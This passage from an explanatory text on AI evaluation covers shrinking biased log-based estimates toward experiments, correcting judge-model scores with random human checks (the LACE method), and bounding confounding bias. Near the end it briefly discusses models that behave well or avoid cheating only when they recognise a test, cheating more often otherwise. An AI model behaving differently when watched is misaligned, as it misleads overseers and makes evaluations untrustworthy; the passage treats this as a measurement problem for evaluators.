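Ψ holds the features of the experimental outputs, Y their scores, and β_log the coefficients fitted to the logs. Ordinary ridge on the experiment has the same formula with zero in place of β_log. At the same λ, the two estimators have equal variance. Grounded therefore has the lower MSE exactly when β_log is closer to the true coefficients than zero is, in a suitably weighted distance, which can easily be the case even when β_log is confounded.

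For a single model's value, the arithmetic is that of one number and one target. Suppose the experiment gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 0.04, and the logs give one with negligible noise but a bias of 0.03. With a weight of w on the logs,

MSE = (1 − w)² × 0.04² + w² × 0.03²

The best weight on the biased estimate is 0.0016/(0.0016 + 0.0009) = 0.64, which lowers the MSE by 64%, from 0.0016 to 0.000576. The biased estimate gets more than half the weight because its bias is smaller than the other estimate's typical error.

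If the bias were 0.1, the same weight would give an MSE 2.7 times that of the experiment alone. We can't tell these cases apart from the logs alone, but we can with the experiment, because the gap between the two estimates is an unbiased estimate of the bias. This differs from the case of a single invalid instrument, where a prior on β could not supply the missing information about the direct effect.

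But those data are noisy. The gap has a standard error of 0.04, which is larger than the bias of 0.03 being estimated. A simple rule estimates the squared bias by subtracting the squared standard error, 0.0016, from the squared gap and setting negative results to zero. It then uses this estimate in the formula for the best weight. If the errors are normal, this rule lowers the MSE by about 34% instead of 64%. At a bias of 0.08 it raises the MSE by about 45%, because in many samples the gap is small by chance. When many models have biases of similar size, empirical Bayes can estimate that size much better by pooling their gaps.

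The summarisation test shows the harm of correcting with too little data. Jin and Syrgkanis took model values estimated from 20,000 log entries and added the average error the experiment revealed for each model, without shrinkage. The table gives the typical error of the corrected values.

| Estimator | No correction | 100 randomised scores | 200 | 800 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OBS-Only | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.041 | 0.031 |
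| CVCI | 0.048 | 0.072 | 0.057 | 0.033 |

With 100 scores for 20 models, each correction rests on about five scores. It barely helped OBS-Only and made CVCI half as wrong again.

A larger experiment also reduces the need for logs. If the standard error in the example were 0.02, the best weight on the logs would be 0.31, and the MSE would fall by 31%.

### Cheap scores from a judge model

A similar combination works when human checking is scarce. A judge model, which is a language model that scores other models' answers, can rate every answer at little cost. Suppose its ratings average 80% across 500 answers. People check a random 100 of these and find that 74% are correct, while the judge's average on the same 100 is 83%. The sample was apparently a little easier than the rest.

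Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, use such ratings only to adjust for the luck of the sample, as Li and Ignatiadis did before shrinking:

estimate = human average − b × (judge's average on the checked answers − judge's average on all answers)

With b = 0.8, the estimate is 74 − 0.8 × 3 = 71.6%. If the judge scored every answer 10 points higher, both of its averages would rise by 10 and the estimate would not change. An evaluator who relied on the judge alone would report 80%, which is probably wrong despite its standard error of under 2 points.

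The coefficient b comes from a ridge regression of the human labels on the judge's signals. Shrinking b to zero leaves the plain human average, so this is one of the few penalties in AI evaluation that shrink towards an estimate that is safe by construction. The estimate is unbiased for any b fixed in advance, and a poor b only makes it less precise. If the goal is to estimate accuracy on these particular answers, the best b multiplies the variance of the human average by 1 − R², where R² is the share of the variation in correctness that the signals explain.

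Zhang and colleagues tested the method, called LACE, on three language models and eight benchmarks of 500 questions, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. They wanted to estimate how accuracy changes with a question's difficulty, length or similar property. LACE combined six signals, including the judge's ratings, comparisons with other models and the tested model's stated confidence. The table shows how many times smaller each method's MSE was than the MSE from human labels alone.

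| Method | 50 labels | 100 labels | 200 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's ratings, converted to a chance of being correct | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Correction with raw judge ratings | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| LACE | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The converted ratings lose part of their advantage as labels accumulate, as expected if some of their error is bias. The correction with raw ratings also uses human labels to remove the judge's bias, but it fixes b at 1 instead of estimating it, and it did worse than using no judge.

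For all of this to work, the answers people check must be chosen at random. If people check only the answers that look suspicious, the difference between the judge's two averages is no longer due to chance, and subtracting it can add bias. LACE also cannot correct errors in the human labels or the test. For example, if a model behaves well because it recognises the test, people will correctly label its behaviour as good, but those labels won't show how it behaves outside the test.

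### When nobody can randomise users

A company may refuse to assign models at random, and an outside evaluator usually can't, but anyone who runs a test can randomise its conditions. An evaluator can randomly assign each run to a version with two or three verdicts, with or without a stated criterion for success, and report the result for every version. For Bronder's game, the evaluator would report strong claims in 18% to 95% of games, depending on the verdicts offered. The real uncertainty is at least as large as this range, which would not reflect a flaw common to all versions.

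An evaluator using logs can state how large the bias might be, as with the direct effect of an invalid instrument. In the summarisation example, model A scores 0.16 higher than model B in the logs. If confounding can move each model's average by at most 0.05, the true gap is between 0.06 and 0.26, so A is still ahead. If it can move each average by more than 0.08, either model could be better. The actual bias in the example is 0.12 for each model, so a bound of 0.05 would have led the evaluator to conclude wrongly that A is better. The evaluator therefore needs evidence for the bound, such as earlier experiments on the same service that compared logged and randomised scores.

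The same approach works for test recognition. Suppose a model cheats in 7% of test runs, but never in runs it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share s of the runs, it cheats in 7%/(1 − s) of the others, which is 14% when s is 50% and 35% when s is 80%. Reporting that range is more informative than reporting a tighter interval around 7%.
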